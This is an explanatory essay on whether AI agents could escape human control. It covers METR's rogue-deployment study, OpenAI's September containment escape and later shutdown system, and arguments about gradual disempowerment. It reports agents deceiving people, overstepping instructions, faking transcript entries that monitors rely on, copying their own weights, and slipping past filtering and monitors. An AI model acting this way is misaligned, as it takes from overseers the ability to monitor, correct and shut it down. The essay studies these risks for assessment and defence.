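The most capable models run on large numbers of specialised chips, which few ordinary company networks have. In July the agents sent commands to Hugging Face's servers, but the models producing those commands stayed where OpenAI had started them. OpenAI could have ended the attack at any point by stopping the jobs, if it had understood what they were doing. To prevent its operator from stopping it this way, a model would have to copy its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, to computers the operator does not control. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., February 2026) describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what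 it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. The report adds that models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing. However, the test results it shows are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and GPT-4o, from 2024.

Copying is no obstacle for an open-weight model, because its developer has already published the weights for anyone to download. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. No company can switch off every copy of such a model, but each copy runs on a machine that its owner can turn off.

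Agents have shown some skill at finding resources for a single task. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account on a public software registry. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, the model tried and failed to get money for a service it needed, then managed with a free one. OpenAI's agents have also used access keys that they found online. But nothing in these incidents suggests that an agent could raise enough money to keep paying for a rack of expensive chips month after month.

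The evidence on whether agents can carry out long plans has changed most since the start of the year. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents reliably failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four and a half days in its timeline of the July attack, which IST cites. The agents also passed their notes to successors, so a plan could outlast the agent that began it. But those agents were trying to pass a test within a few days, while an escaped system would have to keep going for months as people looked for it.

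Surviving that search is probably the hardest requirement. A system would have to predict investigators' next steps and recover each time they found part of it. The best evidence on whether current agents could do this comes from METR.

### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. AI companies are a sensible place to look for problems because their newest models are used there before public release, close to a great deal of computing power. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's written reasoning, along with private information about how the company used and monitored its agents.

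METR examined whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how well such a deployment would withstand security measures. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR found in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as it took little effort to check whether the work was going well. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

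METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. This difference affects whether an agent would keep running without permission, because one that cheats to finish its task has little reason to continue afterward, unlike one that seeks power.

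The evidence on opportunity was more mixed. The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its quality varied. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model got past the existing monitors with modest effort. However, nobody was monitoring the researcher's own notes, and METR thinks that monitors with access to them would have raised the alarm almost immediately. The models in the study had to write out their reasoning to work through hard problems, so monitors could read it.

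METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR was judging what agents could have done, and did not report finding a rogue deployment.

METR also expected this conclusion to become outdated quickly, and more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Two later results give that expectation some support. In July, agents faked entries in the transcripts that monitors and investigators rely on, and in the autumn two OpenAI models broke into the hardest practice network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Both results concern abilities that would help an agent resist a company's attempt to shut it down, but neither shows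 that it could succeed.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its investigation of the July attack and its study of research at Anthropic covered narrower questions, and neither updated the finding about shutdown. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

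### What voluntary access leaves out

The companies took part in METR's study voluntarily, and METR acknowledges that this affected the result. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But because METR's work depends on good relations with them, it objected to their redactions only when it thought the stakes were fairly high. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

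These pressures all push towards a more reassuring report. No company had an interest in showing that small rogue deployments were plausible, so that finding is easier to trust than the finding that large ones would fail. The study also covered only four American companies, so it provides no direct evidence about agents at xAI or at the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models.

### Why expert judgements differ

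Several other judgements of the same risk appeared in 2026, and they appear to conflict. Ajeya Cotra, speaking for herself, not for METR, gave the most alarming one in August.

| Source | Date | What it judged | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | February | Whether AI systems could put themselves beyond anyone's control | They lacked the abilities |
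| METR | February to March | Whether agents inside four companies could run without knowledge or permission | Plausible on a small scale, but they could not survive a serious effort to stop them |
| The Singapore Consensus | July | Which safety research matters most | Behaviour that undermines control is now a major problem in testing, and an early warning |
| IST | 6 August | How serious the summer's incidents were | Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5 |
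| Cotra | Late August | How far the July attack had moved towards an AI takeover | More than halfway, starting from the cheating known six months earlier |

Dates explain some of the difference. The International AI Safety Report reviewed published research, which lags behind the models that companies are using. METR reached its conclusion only weeks later but had access to the companies' best internal models, which partly explains why the two assessments differ. The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. When IST gave its rating, METR (2026) had not yet reported on how the July agents had worked together, and IST listed this among its open questions.

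The July attack fell far short of loss of control as the International AI Safety Report defines it, because people could still regain control. METR's definition of a rogue deployment is much easier to meet, but it is unclear whether the attack meets even that one, because OpenAI had started the agents on purpose but had not permitted what they did.

IST's Level 2, a warning level, applies when worrying behaviour moves from a test environment to real systems, and when several signs indicate the same problem. In the summer's incidents, that problem was agents acquiring resources nobody had authorised them to have. IST says the behaviour occurred "in deployment, not just in testing", which is a little strained, since all the incidents began as tests and only the victims' computers were in ordinary use. Operators can fix all three conditions that IST found behind every incident: some safety filters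 were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet.

Once the definitions are clear, the first four rows of the table are compatible. Someone could believe that agents could not escape human control in February, that they could have started something small and fragile inside an AI company, and that the summer's incidents were a serious warning.

Cotra's view relies more on personal judgement. Early in the year, researchers knew of cheating such as an agent editing the tests that its code had to pass. She thinks another jump as large as the one from that cheating to the July attack could lead agents to try hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company, and that they would probably be able to establish one within about six months. The agents might then draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, gaining influence as staff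 handed over more of their work.

"More than halfway" is hard to assess because nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. Most of the jump that Cotra describes was in scale, cooperation and willingness to deceive, and progress in those areas need not bring equal progress in surviving a shutdown, which was the subject of METR's reassuring finding. IST also judged that the agents were trying to complete their tasks and had no broader goal. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the evidence was insufficient to determine how current abilities and tendencies would scale up to loss of control.

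Cotra's argument about detection is stronger. Investigators could reconstruct much of what the July agents did, but those agents made little effort to hide from people, so this is poor evidence that investigators could do the same with agents that were trying to deceive them. Detection is also where METR's finding is most likely to be out of date, because a company cannot launch a high-priority effort to shut down an unauthorized system until it suspects there is one.

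### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

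The escape was minor but embarrassing, because OpenAI had strengthened its security after the attack on Hugging Face and, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, the upgrades had proved insufficient. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and stopped running them with tools. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model that had escaped.

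During the pause, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing this kind of training. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

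OpenAI also rebuilt its training environment so that models now work without live internet access, and had its strongest models attack that environment. This comes closer to a fair test of containment than the events of July did. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, reports that the attacking models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. The results show that even containment designed with July in mind had holes that a capable model could find. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes containment as one layer among several, alongside training, monitoring and safeguards that block particular actions.

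### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI responded to the failed shutdown with a central system for tracking and stopping the models that run on its research computers. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if Control Room itself goes down. A fault in the shutdown mechanism should therefore stop the models, whereas in September such a fault left one running.

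The September timings show how much difference this could make. If the person who acknowledged the alert had been able to halt the run at once, it would have ended less than 19 minutes after the escape:

15 minutes + 3 minutes + 35 seconds = 18 minutes 35 seconds

It actually lasted about 2 hours 48 minutes. The agents in the July attack together averaged about 2.7 actions a minute. At that rate, they could take about 400 more actions in a further two and a half hours, but only one or two in 35 seconds. They could still take nearly 50 in 18 minutes, so most of the remaining danger comes from the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. A faster switch would have made little difference in July, when the attack went on for days before anyone at OpenAI connected it with the company's own test.

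Halting a model also doesn't undo its earlier actions. It doesn't recover stolen data, and a malicious package may already be running on strangers' computers. Control Room couldn't stop a copy of a model on someone else's machine, or an open-weight model that OpenAI never ran. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to become about as capable as its own soon, and their operators may have no comparable system.

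Building a working off switch for a closed model on its developer's computers is an engineering problem, and OpenAI appears to have made good progress on it. That supports the tool claim, at least while the model stays on those computers and monitoring detects a problem in time to act.

### When people can stop a system but no longer dare to

An off switch is useful only if people are willing to use it. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system plan its shifts, beds and drug orders for ten years, and the staff who used to do this work retire. The system obeys every instruction, and the managers can turn it off. But turning it off would close the operating theatres the same afternoon, so they leave it running even after they begin to suspect that it is making bad decisions.

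This would be an extreme case of passive loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues distinguish from active loss of control, where a system works against the people overseeing it. METR's search for rogue deployments would not detect passive loss of control, because every system involved would be running with permission.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made the fullest argument for this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Voting and consumer choice also give people some direct control, but much of people's influence comes from being hard to replace.

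If AI takes over more of this work, people lose that influence even if no AI system disobeys. A government that raises most of its money from automated companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy, educated or content. Losses in one area can make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies with more economic power can press for laws that favour further automation, and media produced by AI can make the change seem normal. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible and end in humanity's permanent loss of power.

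### Objections to the argument from dependence

People already depend on technologies that they could not safely switch off. A long power cut would kill many people, yet people still consider the electricity grid to be under human control because engineers maintain it and governments regulate it. Dependence alone is therefore not loss of control. But the comparison with the grid fails to the extent that AI takes over decisions as well as labour, such as whom to hire or what to tell a minister, because people may then lose the knowledge they need to judge those decisions.

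Another objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners remain in control, and voters can tax and regulate them. On this view, the danger is that a few people will have too much power, an old political problem with familiar remedies. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require everyone to lose power at the same rate, and owners who must hand over decisions to keep up with competitors may have less freedom than their legal ownership suggests. The objection is strongest for the near future, while courts, parliaments and armies still consist of people.

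It is also unclear why people with capable and obedient AI advisers would drift into disaster without noticing. They could ask the advisers where current trends were leading and how to change course. This makes the gloomiest outcome less likely, but people can recognize a problem and still fail to solve it. For example, each company might see that all of them would be better off keeping more people in charge, but still automate because its rivals were doing so.

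So far there is little sign that economies have stopped needing people. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no link between AI and overall employment, although other research found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Those studies cover the early years of a fast-growing technology, so they are weak evidence about the next decade. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow in important work, people will have time to notice a growing dependence and keep ways to reverse it, such as retaining staff who can still do the job by hand.

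The Singapore Consensus notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, which may make the oversight hard for their staff to understand and verify. A person at OpenAI can now halt a model in 35 seconds, but may depend on another model to detect when that is necessary.
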